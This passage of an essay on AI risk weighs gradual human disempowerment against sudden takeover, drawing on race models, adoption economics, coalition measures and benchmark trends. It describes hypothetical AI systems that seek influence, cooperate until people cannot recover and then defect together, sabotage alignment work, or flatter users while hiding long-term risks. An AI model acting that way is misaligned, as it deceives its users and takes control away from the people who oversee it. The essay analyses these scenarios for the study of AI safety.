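Accumulating harms also make survival harder to describe. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, points out that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the usual order of reasoning by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could save it. This approach works well for a single threat that a ban or a technical barrier might stop. When harms accumulate, survival might consist of hundreds of ordinary successes, such as a court ruling, a security patch or an effective retraining scheme, none of which would appear to have saved humanity on its own.

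Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning is good at whatever people can measure quickly, so it will improve faster at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and faster at persuading voters than at helping them work out whom to vote for. At first, people notice when a measure differs from what they want and choose a better one. Eventually, the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, and the measures determine society's course instead of what people want. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, he presents it as a consequence of failing to solve a version of the alignment problem.

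He also describes a "bang". Some systems may do well in training because they seek influence, and being useful is a good way to get it. These systems keep cooperating as long as people could recover from a large failure of automated systems. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes recovery impossible, and many of them stop cooperating at about the same time. This complicates the idea that slow takeoff at least protects against sudden takeover, because a gradual handover of armies, power grids and police forces could create the conditions for a sudden loss of control years later.

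Critch focuses on a process that continues no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who leads. In one version of the Production Web, companies automate management first, and in another, engineering. In a third, banks and regulators adapt and demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and the rest follow or lose significance. In every version, the companies end up using resources that people need to live. Aligning or shutting down a single company would not be enough to stop this, so Critch would also try to reduce the competitive pressure.

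However, his stories still involve some misalignment. Training gave the companies' systems opaque objectives that reward productive business practices, and these objectives turn out to conflict with human survival. At the panel company, an assistant that fully understood its owners' interests might have warned them early. So the dispute is partly about whether "aligned" describes a system that follows every instruction but never considers what its user would want in twenty years.

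An evolutionary version of the argument applies even if AI systems care about people a little. Some will care more than others, and some will be more willing to grab resources and copy themselves. The systems that expand fastest will make up a growing share of the total, whether or not they care most about people, so a slight concern for people could disappear over many generations. On this view, a smooth takeoff ends well only if people, or AI systems acting for them, use the time to build lasting safeguards. Sufficiently capable AI systems might also agree to stop competing, but they would have to do so before selection removed their concern for people.

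### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these accounts are far too smooth. In Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues, he finds plenty of feedback that makes matters worse, none that slows the process, and a mostly passive public. People have often resisted such changes. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and deliberately poisoned training data, and unions in the creative industries have struck over its use. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

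Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States and may cope better with job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies and public debate. He expects AI to spread at different speeds, with reversals and open conflict. In what he calls a "social singularity", people's expectation of superhuman AI may even change politics enough to redirect or halt its development before it arrives.

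He is right that a story with no serious opposition is unlikely to come true as written, but he overstates how passive the people in these stories are. Christiano expects populist movements for reform and some governments to slow AI down, but he thinks the movements will aim at the wrong targets and the cautious countries will fall behind. In Critch's version with adaptable banks, some people demand that governments shut the companies down, but officials can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

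The outcome then depends on whether resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. His best point is that people who act because they expect to lose their influence can act while they still have it. A strike at the panel company would cost its owners a great deal in the first year and nothing once the factory runs without workers. People could miss this chance if wages were still rising, as the model in *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts for the early stages.

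### Truthful advisers and human owners

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks who would lose power and why they would let it happen. People will stop earning wages, but humans currently own all the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people. If they do earn wages, cheap copying could push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them, or governments could tax their wages at more than 50% and give the money to citizens. Humans would then have most of the money, so they would also decide which films, news and companions were worth making.

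The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would be harder still to disempower. If developers had solved alignment, these leaders could ask a truthful superintelligent assistant whether their policies would lead them to lose power. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to slow down. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement would face consequences later, and AI could help them negotiate. The essay concludes that competition might well concentrate power among very few people but probably wouldn't take it from everyone. Its guess is that a world where everybody loses power even though alignment works is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

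Critch sees the danger very differently. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he estimated an additional 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Neither figure comes from a model that others can check. They also measure different things, since Critch's covers gradual extinction whether or not developers have solved alignment.

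The ownership argument weakens one step in the case for gradual disempowerment, because automation alone does not explain how people would come to own less than AI does. But people can own something without controlling it, as the panel company's directors found. Christiano imagines investors who hold shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats lost it to other people, so the example shows that wealth can fail to preserve influence, but not that AI systems would gain that influence.

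Truthful AI advisers can help much only if people want the truth and are able to act on it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case for the other side by describing a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting models for customers. People increasingly buy assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Some providers still sell truthful systems, but most customers take the warnings as an attack on their way of life. The few who listen have to use misaligned AI themselves to keep their share of the economy.

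A further objection in the essay is that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger only if AI systems are aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to protect people's interests. Developers would have millions of very fast AI systems working on alignment for years, so this middle state might not last. Decent systems would help build better ones, while bad enough systems would sabotage the work, which brings back the risk of a takeover. This assumes that customers and developers would choose the better-aligned product once somebody knew how to make it, but they may prefer one that closes deals faster.

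If a small elite keeps control, everyone else has still been gradually disempowered, but the remedies would be different. Spreading ownership more widely and giving voters more power against executives would help if the danger is concentrated power. These measures would do less if owners could no longer direct what they own.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people adopt technology slowly and unevenly. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains the three stages they distinguish. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor considered most advances in generative AI up to then to be invention. They also reject the idea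 that technology determines its own future and emphasise the role of institutions in shaping it.

Slow diffusion would give the panel company's town years to respond. Competitors would need time to trust the software, builders would have to change their purchasing systems, and insurers might insist on a human signature. Legislators could watch the first few industries automate before deciding what to allow in the rest. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly suggests that much of the research could wait until people understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help.

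But Kulveit and colleagues never assumed that adoption would be quick. A company that gradually stops checking contracts over fifteen years still loses that oversight. Slow adoption prevents the loss only if people recognise it during those years and are willing to pay for a remedy. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong, since they really will be getting richer for a while. Jedlička, who is otherwise sceptical of gradual scenarios, mentions the combustion engine, whose effect on the climate became clear only after whole economies depended on it. Industrial societies had a century to adapt, but for much of that time they deepened their dependence on the engine by building roads.

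### Is losing influence a catastrophe?

Someone could accept all of this and not be troubled by it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could be better at running a ministry. It argues that refusing to hand over control to such a system could be a grave mistake. On this view, it doesn't matter who makes a decision as long as it is good for people. Even Kulveit and colleagues accept that a world of relative disempowerment might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

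They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and media have helped some Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach larger audiences than ever, yet their cultures have little influence on the states around them. Even if the analogy to AI is weak, the example shows that a community can flourish in some respects while others decide its future.

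Those who want people to stay in charge have two reasons. One is a matter of principle. Democracies don't take away a citizen's vote because somebody else has better judgement, so it is unclear why the existence of a wiser machine should justify doing so. The other is practical and applies even if human control has no value in itself. If people hand over decisions and the AI turns out to be less well aligned than it seemed, they need a way to take those decisions back. A town that lets software run its buses for a trial year can do this, but a country whose army, courts and food supply all depend on AI may not be able to. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with delegation that people cannot reverse, for which the case is much weaker.

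### More time for erosion, more time to adapt

The weak form of the erosion claim holds up, because each of the main objections relies on people doing something they might fail to do. They might protest too late, ignore truthful advisers, or spend decades of slow adoption enjoying cheaper goods instead of acting to keep control. But the claim doesn't establish how likely people are to lose control. The case for it consists largely of stories and historical analogies, and no society has ever been through a transition in which human labour stopped mattering.

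The strong form adds that slowness and competition make the loss more likely. Several of the writers who worry most about gradual loss give reasons to doubt that slowness does. Christiano thinks the problems he describes are worse when progress is relatively fast, though he is still scared if people have several years. Critch thinks harmful competitive processes can arise at any speed. In one of his stories, software-run businesses have deals with almost every major company within 150 days. He also notes that slow wars leave more chances to make peace than fast ones. Kulveit and colleagues say that societies gradually learn to resist things like spam and online radicalisation, and that faster cultural change would leave them less time to learn.

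Extra time could still make things worse if the pressure to delegate builds every year. In the earlier example, the company that keeps human approval has 41% of combined sales after five years but only 18% after twenty. If AI stayed at the same level throughout, the extra fifteen years would only give the company more time to lose market share. But if each step in delegation has to wait for a more capable system, slower progress spreads the same steps over more elections, court cases and public inquiries. Both effects are probably real, and nobody knows which is larger.

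The case that multipolarity contributes to the loss of human control is stronger. Critch thinks self-replicating factories are more likely to develop when many parties compete, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest. Agreements to slow down are also harder to reach and enforce among twenty companies than among three. A single dominant developer could let its customers keep requiring human approval without worrying about a rival, but everyone would then depend on that developer's intentions, which is another way of losing influence.

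Extra time is more useful if it comes before AI can replace most workers. Until then, people can put pressure on companies and governments because they can strike and because governments need their taxes and military service. After that, people could still use the extra time to protest, but they would have much less leverage.

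## Formal models of small steps, races and delegation

Suppose AI develops in *N* steps, and each step carries a probability *p* of a disaster that people cannot undo, given that they got through the earlier ones. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

As an illustration, 50 steps with a 1% risk each give a total risk of about 39%. Making the steps smaller does not reduce the total if it only divides the same risk more finely. A hundred steps at 0.5% each also give about 39%.

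The benefit of gradual progress comes from what people learn between steps. If the first step carries a 1% risk and people learn enough to cut the risk by a tenth at each later step, the total risk over 50 steps is about 9.5%, and it stays below 10% however many steps follow. If each system is instead harder to control than the last and the risk grows by 5% a step, the fiftieth step alone carries a risk of about 11% and the total reaches about 88%.

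Whether the risk falls or rises depends on whether control keeps up with capability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis of how AI could cause a permanent catastrophe, write the gap between the two as

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*).

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster, even if both grow smoothly. But nobody has a common scale for measuring them, and knowing whether the gap is widening isn't enough to tell whether people are safe, because that also depends on how wide it is.

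The effect of a slower takeoff on total risk also depends on whether the risk comes with each gain in capability or with each year. If competition between developers carries a 1% risk of permanent loss of control every year, the total risk is about 10% for a ten-year takeoff and about 39% for a fifty-year takeoff. If each gain in capability carries the 1% risk instead, spreading the same gains over more years doesn't change the total risk unless people use the extra time to learn.

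The formula assumes that every disaster is permanent. If people could recover from nine disasters in ten, the chance of a permanent one over 50 steps would be about 5%. The formula also assumes that each step adds a new 1% risk. If the 1% is instead the chance that all developers share a mistake that would cause a disaster at the first step or not at all, the total risk over the 50 steps is still 1%, because the mistake poses no danger after the first step.

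### Blocking one risk exposes another

Suppose, again for illustration, that 20% of futures end in sudden takeover and a quarter of the rest end in gradual disempowerment. Each outcome then has a probability of 20%, so 40% of futures end badly. Now suppose slow takeoff rules out sudden takeover completely. A quarter of all futures then end in gradual disempowerment, so its probability rises from 20% to 25% even though nothing about how it works has changed. The total probability of a bad outcome falls from 40% to 25%.

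Slow takeoff is well worth having in this example, but it removes only 15 percentage points of risk, less than the 20 that sudden takeover accounted for. The whole benefit would disappear if slow takeoff also raised the chance of disempowerment among futures without a takeover from 25% to 40%. The strong form of the erosion claim is about this conditional chance.

Sienicki and Sienicki set out the same bookkeeping more generally. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, *E* a permanent loss of human life, civilization or influence, and *Q* the chance of avoiding *E* after *C* has happened. Then

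P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

Gradual disempowerment can belong to the last term, since it doesn't require an acute disaster. Anyone who estimates existential risk using only the probability of a catastrophe and the probability that people recover from it implicitly sets that term to zero.

They also point out that *Q* can fall while people become safer. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and people would recover in eight cases out of ten, so the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 2%. A safety measure then prevents most of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the others, leaving a 2% chance of catastrophe with even odds of recovery. The risk of permanent loss has halved to 1%, but *Q* has dropped from 80% to 50% because the measure prevented a larger share of the recoverable catastrophes.

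### A race to build the first AI

The time-to-fix argument depends on developers applying safety measures that may slow them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each developer has a reason to skip such measures. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

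A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs.

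The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The two balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the safety of the winner, once there are enough teams for anyone to cut corners at all.

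The other two cases allow for more knowledge. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take risks to catch up. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to full safety. With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
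|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more information usually raise the chance of disaster, but both rules have exceptions. Adding teams can help when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When skill and enmity both matter little, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, knowing each other's capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%, though it is lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know even their own.

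The result for a fully informed race is especially relevant to a multipolar takeoff, because the leaders in such a takeoff are closely matched. If enmity is at its highest and the leader's advantage is only a tenth of what a team could gain by dropping all precautions, the leader chooses a safety level of 10%. A leader far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win.

Slowness has no such clear effect, because the model does not represent time. Armstrong and colleagues mention that in a race lasting some time, teams might gradually lower their precautions in response to each other until they reach the equilibrium. More time could therefore reduce safety, but teams could also use it to build trust, merge or agree on common aims, all of which lower the risk in the model.

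The model has only one race, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so recovery is impossible. If early disasters were small, teams could become more careful after seeing one, and the equilibrium would change. The results would also change if safety helped a team win, for example because customers refused to buy unreliable AI. The model covers disasters caused by the winner's AI, so it is relevant to whether competition would waste the time that gradual progress provides. It does not cover what happens to human influence after a safe AI wins.

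### Waiting to find out about harm

Even if developers race, the rest of society can decide how quickly to use what they build. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast an economy should adopt a new technology whose productivity grows faster than the old one's but which may turn out to be harmful. In their model, nobody knows at the start whether there will be a "disaster", the discovery of serious misuse or other social harm. If there is one, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back.

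A planner in this model learns simply by waiting. In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. The planner should adopt the technology in a sector once

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*,

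where *μ* is the current chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, *λ* the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if so, *η* the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back, and *L* the value lost by being stuck. As *μ* falls and the new technology pulls ahead, more sectors pass the test. The least dangerous ones go first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

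In the example, half of the adopting sectors would get stuck, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because a delay matters less when most of the benefits lie in the future. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress instead justifies wider adoption.

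Unregulated companies adopt AI too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could be among the first. A uniform tax would slow adoption everywhere without correcting the order. Sector-specific taxes or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could correct it, but regulators would need to know roughly how dangerous each sector is.

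The case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse, and that early adoption might either raise the risk or help people learn about it.

A less obvious assumption is that everybody would notice a disaster. "No news is good news" is sound reasoning in that case, but poor reasoning about a loss of influence that feels like convenience for decades. A planner who followed this rule during a gradual disempowerment would grow more confident every year and so delegate more.

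### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may not learn about a technology's harms until they use it. The earlier model assumes that people discover harm over time even if nobody adopts the technology, which he calls "lab learning". His own model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so people learn nothing if nobody adopts it.

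A numerical example shows how much this matters. Let AI bring a benefit of 1 in each period and, if harmful, damage of 4, and let the planner value the second period at 0.9 of the first. The best share of the economy to adopt AI in the first period is then:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning possible | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | about 69% |
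| 26% | 0% | 100% | about 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(These figures come from maximising the model's payoffs directly, since some formulas printed in the January 2024 manuscript don't follow from them.)

At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. If people can switch back, they keep the technology only if it proves harmless, which is worth an expected 0.63. This outweighs the first-period loss, so the experiment is worthwhile, but only if people can switch back. If there were nothing to learn, the planner would adopt AI everywhere at a 20% chance of harm and avoid it altogether at 26%. Instead, at 20% the planner keeps AI out of about a third of the economy to avoid being stuck with a harmful technology, and at 26% tries it in nearly half of the economy to find out more.

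When adoption is irreversible, lab learning also gives optimists a reason to hold back, and in this example the reason is stronger than with learning from use. If researchers had a 50% chance of discovering the harm in the first period without anyone using AI, then at a 20% chance of harm the planner should adopt no AI until the second period. At a 26% chance of harm, lab learning, unlike learning from use, gives a planner who would otherwise avoid AI no reason to try it early. When adoption is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to hurry or to wait.

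Gans thinks laboratory tests can identify direct effects but may miss those that appear only when many people change their behaviour. A social media algorithm could look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Gradual disempowerment would be an effect of this kind. Testing one company's purchasing software would reveal almost nothing about a market in which every company has stopped checking contracts. People would therefore have to learn about gradual disempowerment by using AI, and they might not be able to reverse it. In the model, the best choice is then partial adoption or none, depending on how likely harm seems at the outset.

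Even partial adoption helps only if people can detect harm while they can still respond. If everybody used AI and nobody could recognise the loss of control, people would learn nothing that justified the risk. Gans suggests preparing for bad news, for example by funding alternative AI designs that people could switch to. He warns that by the time a harm appears, the dominant design may be too far ahead for the others to be usable. In his model, better protection against harm also reduces the need to learn through early adoption, because people have less to lose from being wrong.

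### Measuring who still decides

None of these models describes how people would lose influence. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this loss with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their report for RAND, a US policy research organisation, centres on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

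Take a committee of nine people that decides by majority. Any five members form a minimal coalition, and there are 126 ways to choose them. AI could reduce people's influence over the committee by three mechanisms:

- **Human disenfranchisement.** AI takes over some of the committee's work and it shrinks to three people. Everyone who votes is still human, but two people can now settle what used to take five.
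- **AI enfranchisement.** AI systems replace members one at a time. The number of all-human minimal coalitions falls from 126 to 56, then to 21, 6, 1 and 0.
- **Agenda control.** All nine members remain, but software chooses the three proposals they see out of forty. They can still vote however they like, though only on what the software has let through.

The second case shows why someone might track coalitions over time. The first replacement removes more than half of the coalitions in which people could decide without AI, even though people still hold eight of the nine seats. After the fifth replacement, people can't pass any motion without an AI system's vote, including one to take the seats back.

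Agenda control is harder to detect. All 126 human coalitions still formally exist, but none can choose a proposal that never reaches the committee. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism because people wouldn't know about the options they had lost. Any measure of the committee's power would need to include the software that draws up the shortlist.

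Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They also identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Tracking membership is essential because a committee that required unanimity would also have only one minimal coalition, made up of all its members. A single minimal coalition would mean a loss of human control only if people had little say in it or were not part of it.

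The end state follows mathematically from the model, but the claim that people couldn't regain control depends on further assumptions, of which Boudreaux gives three. The AI systems in control would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. The result would change if a rule reserved a majority of seats for people, or if an AI system always voted to restore people when asked. It would also change if an AI system that faithfully followed its owner's wishes when voting were treated as an extension of that person. The number of AI seats would then overstate the loss of control, although the owner might have gained power over everyone else.

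A model described by MIT gives some formal support to the worry about lost skills. In the model, general knowledge lasts only if people keep making an effort to learn, and AI that gives them good information reduces their reason to do so. Moderately accurate AI can leave society better off, but very accurate AI can do more harm through lost knowledge than good through better answers. There can also be a tipping point if shared knowledge falls below a critical level. On these assumptions, improving the AI does not solve the problem and could make it worse.

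Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, and want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. RAND is developing "agency audits" for new AI models, and Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of task each system handles. The model does not forecast how quickly any of these would change, or whether a slow takeoff would make the changes more likely.

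### When delegation becomes permanent

A committee can lose influence for a year and then regain it, so measuring influence at one moment can't establish that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki use one quantity for how much meaningful influence people have now and another for the chance that they will keep or regain it. In a country that had handed its tax system to AI, people might have little influence over taxation now but a high chance of regaining it if the country still employed tax inspectors who knew how to do the job.

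This account of gradual delegation has four stages. People transfer important decisions to AI, their real influence shrinks, they lose every realistic way of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each transition needs its own evidence. Delegation alone is little evidence of the later stages, since people delegate constantly and usually keep the ability to change the rules or choose someone else.

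Dependence could move people from the second stage to the third. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to switch off an AI system, but no other way to keep a hospital or a power grid running. As its staff forget how to do the work, switching off the system becomes more disruptive every year, even if the law stays the same and the system never resists. Independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills and rehearsed procedures for switching back would all make it less disruptive.

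A slow takeoff could either preserve people's ability to return to working without AI or eliminate it. If a hospital runs one day a month without its AI system, it will have rehearsed 120 times over ten years of gradual adoption. If it never does, most of the staff who remember the old procedures may have left by the end of those ten years.

Sienicki and Sienicki ask that anyone calling a loss of control permanent explain why every realistic way to regain it would remain unavailable, because people's failure to regain control by some date doesn't prove that they never will. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for any of the four stages, so their analysis can't show whether slow progress makes people more likely to go through them.

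## Trend data and expert surveys on how gradual progress is

Whether AI progress is continuous, slow and multipolar is partly an empirical question. Most AI tests do little to answer it because they are useful for only a few years. At first no model can answer the questions, and soon every good model can, so researchers write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Two measures cover a long enough period to show a trend. One puts many tests on a common scale, and the other measures AI by how long people need to do the same work.

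### A common scale for many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the scores from dozens of tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and tests on one scale. The predicted score of a model on a test is

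score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the test's difficulty, and *α* how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%. Epoch can estimate all three numbers because many models have taken several of the same tests. As Epoch AI explains, a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult tests, and a test counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The units are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another model's. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

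Epoch AI found, using data up to 1 September 2026, that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Progress can speed up without being discontinuous. In Epoch's figures, o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, scored 142.7 when the trend for earlier models stood at about 134.3, which put it roughly 16 months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' test requires a lead of ten years for even a moderate discontinuity, so by that standard progress stayed continuous. But a developer who had used the earlier trend to schedule a safeguard for a model like o1 would have been more than a year late.

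Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, above the 168 that Epoch's trend line projected in September for the middle of that month. Epoch gave a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164.5 and 174. The comparison is rough because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds data, and GPT-4 has 126 points in one edition and 122 in the other. But GPT-5 has 150 in both, and the record has risen 24 points in the fifteen months since its release, or about 19 points a year. One high score isn't enough to tell whether the slope has changed again.

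### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before AI fails at it half the time. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, not by how long the AI runs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range. The easiest are single steps in software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR runs each model on the tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

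Someone deciding what to delegate would want a success rate higher than 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, where it is relatively clear whether the work succeeded.

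The 50% horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that AI models complete with a 50% success rate, grew from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. Since 2023 it has doubled every 129 days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 31 of those tasks take people eight hours or more, up from 14 before January 2026. The measure has therefore become less precise as models have reached the longer tasks that matter most for the argument about takeoff.

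How long people have to prepare depends heavily on the doubling time. A month of work is about 167 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones takes about 7.4 doublings, and going from 17-hour tasks takes 3.3. The table uses three doubling times: the seven months METR first found for the period since 2019, the four months or so several forecasters now assume, and the 89 days METR calculated in January 2026 for models released since 2024. The last column shows how much the horizon grows while developers spend 18 months on a fix.

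| Doubling time | From 1 hour to 167 hours | From 17 hours to 167 hours | Growth during an 18-month fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months | 23 months | 6 times |
| 4 months | 30 months | 13 months | 23 times |
| 89 days | 22 months | 10 months | 71 times |

Progress is equally smooth in all three rows, but the same amount of progress takes more than four years in the first row and less than two in the last.

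It is also unclear how long the horizon would have to be before AI could replace the people who build it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project call this a huge weakness of their own earlier method. They aren't sure that any finite horizon would be long enough. They also note that people strongly disagree about how much the doublings will speed up.

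### Jumps on single tests

A test score can jump even when capability rises smoothly. On a test with a difficulty of 150 in Epoch's formula, a model at 145 scores 27% and a model at 155 scores 73% if *α* is 0.2. If *α* is 1, the same two models score less than 1% and more than 99%. At 14 points a year, capability rises from 145 to 155 in about nine months, so scores on the steeper test can go from near zero to near perfect in that time without any break in the trend.

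This may explain part of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score below 1% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score, and on the same day it reached 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Some of the differences between scores therefore come from how people run a model.

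Comparing successive models from one company can also make progress look more sudden than it is. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June 2026. But The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored about 75%, which means that much of the gain was Anthropic catching up.

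Other jumps are harder to explain away. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, more than double its predecessor's 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra's 29.8%. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for some of these tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The same model improved only slightly on the previous best score on FrontierSWE, a programming test, from 65.5% to 69.9%.

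An average can hide such a difference. For example, an index might average 40 tests, one of which measures the ability to break into computer networks. If every score usually rises by one point a month, but one month the hacking score rises by 40 while the others rise by one as usual, the index rises by about two points instead of one. Anyone watching only the index would probably dismiss the extra point as noise. Epoch's method is more complicated than an average, but it also produces one number, and if no test covers a dangerous skill, that number can't reflect a jump in it at all.

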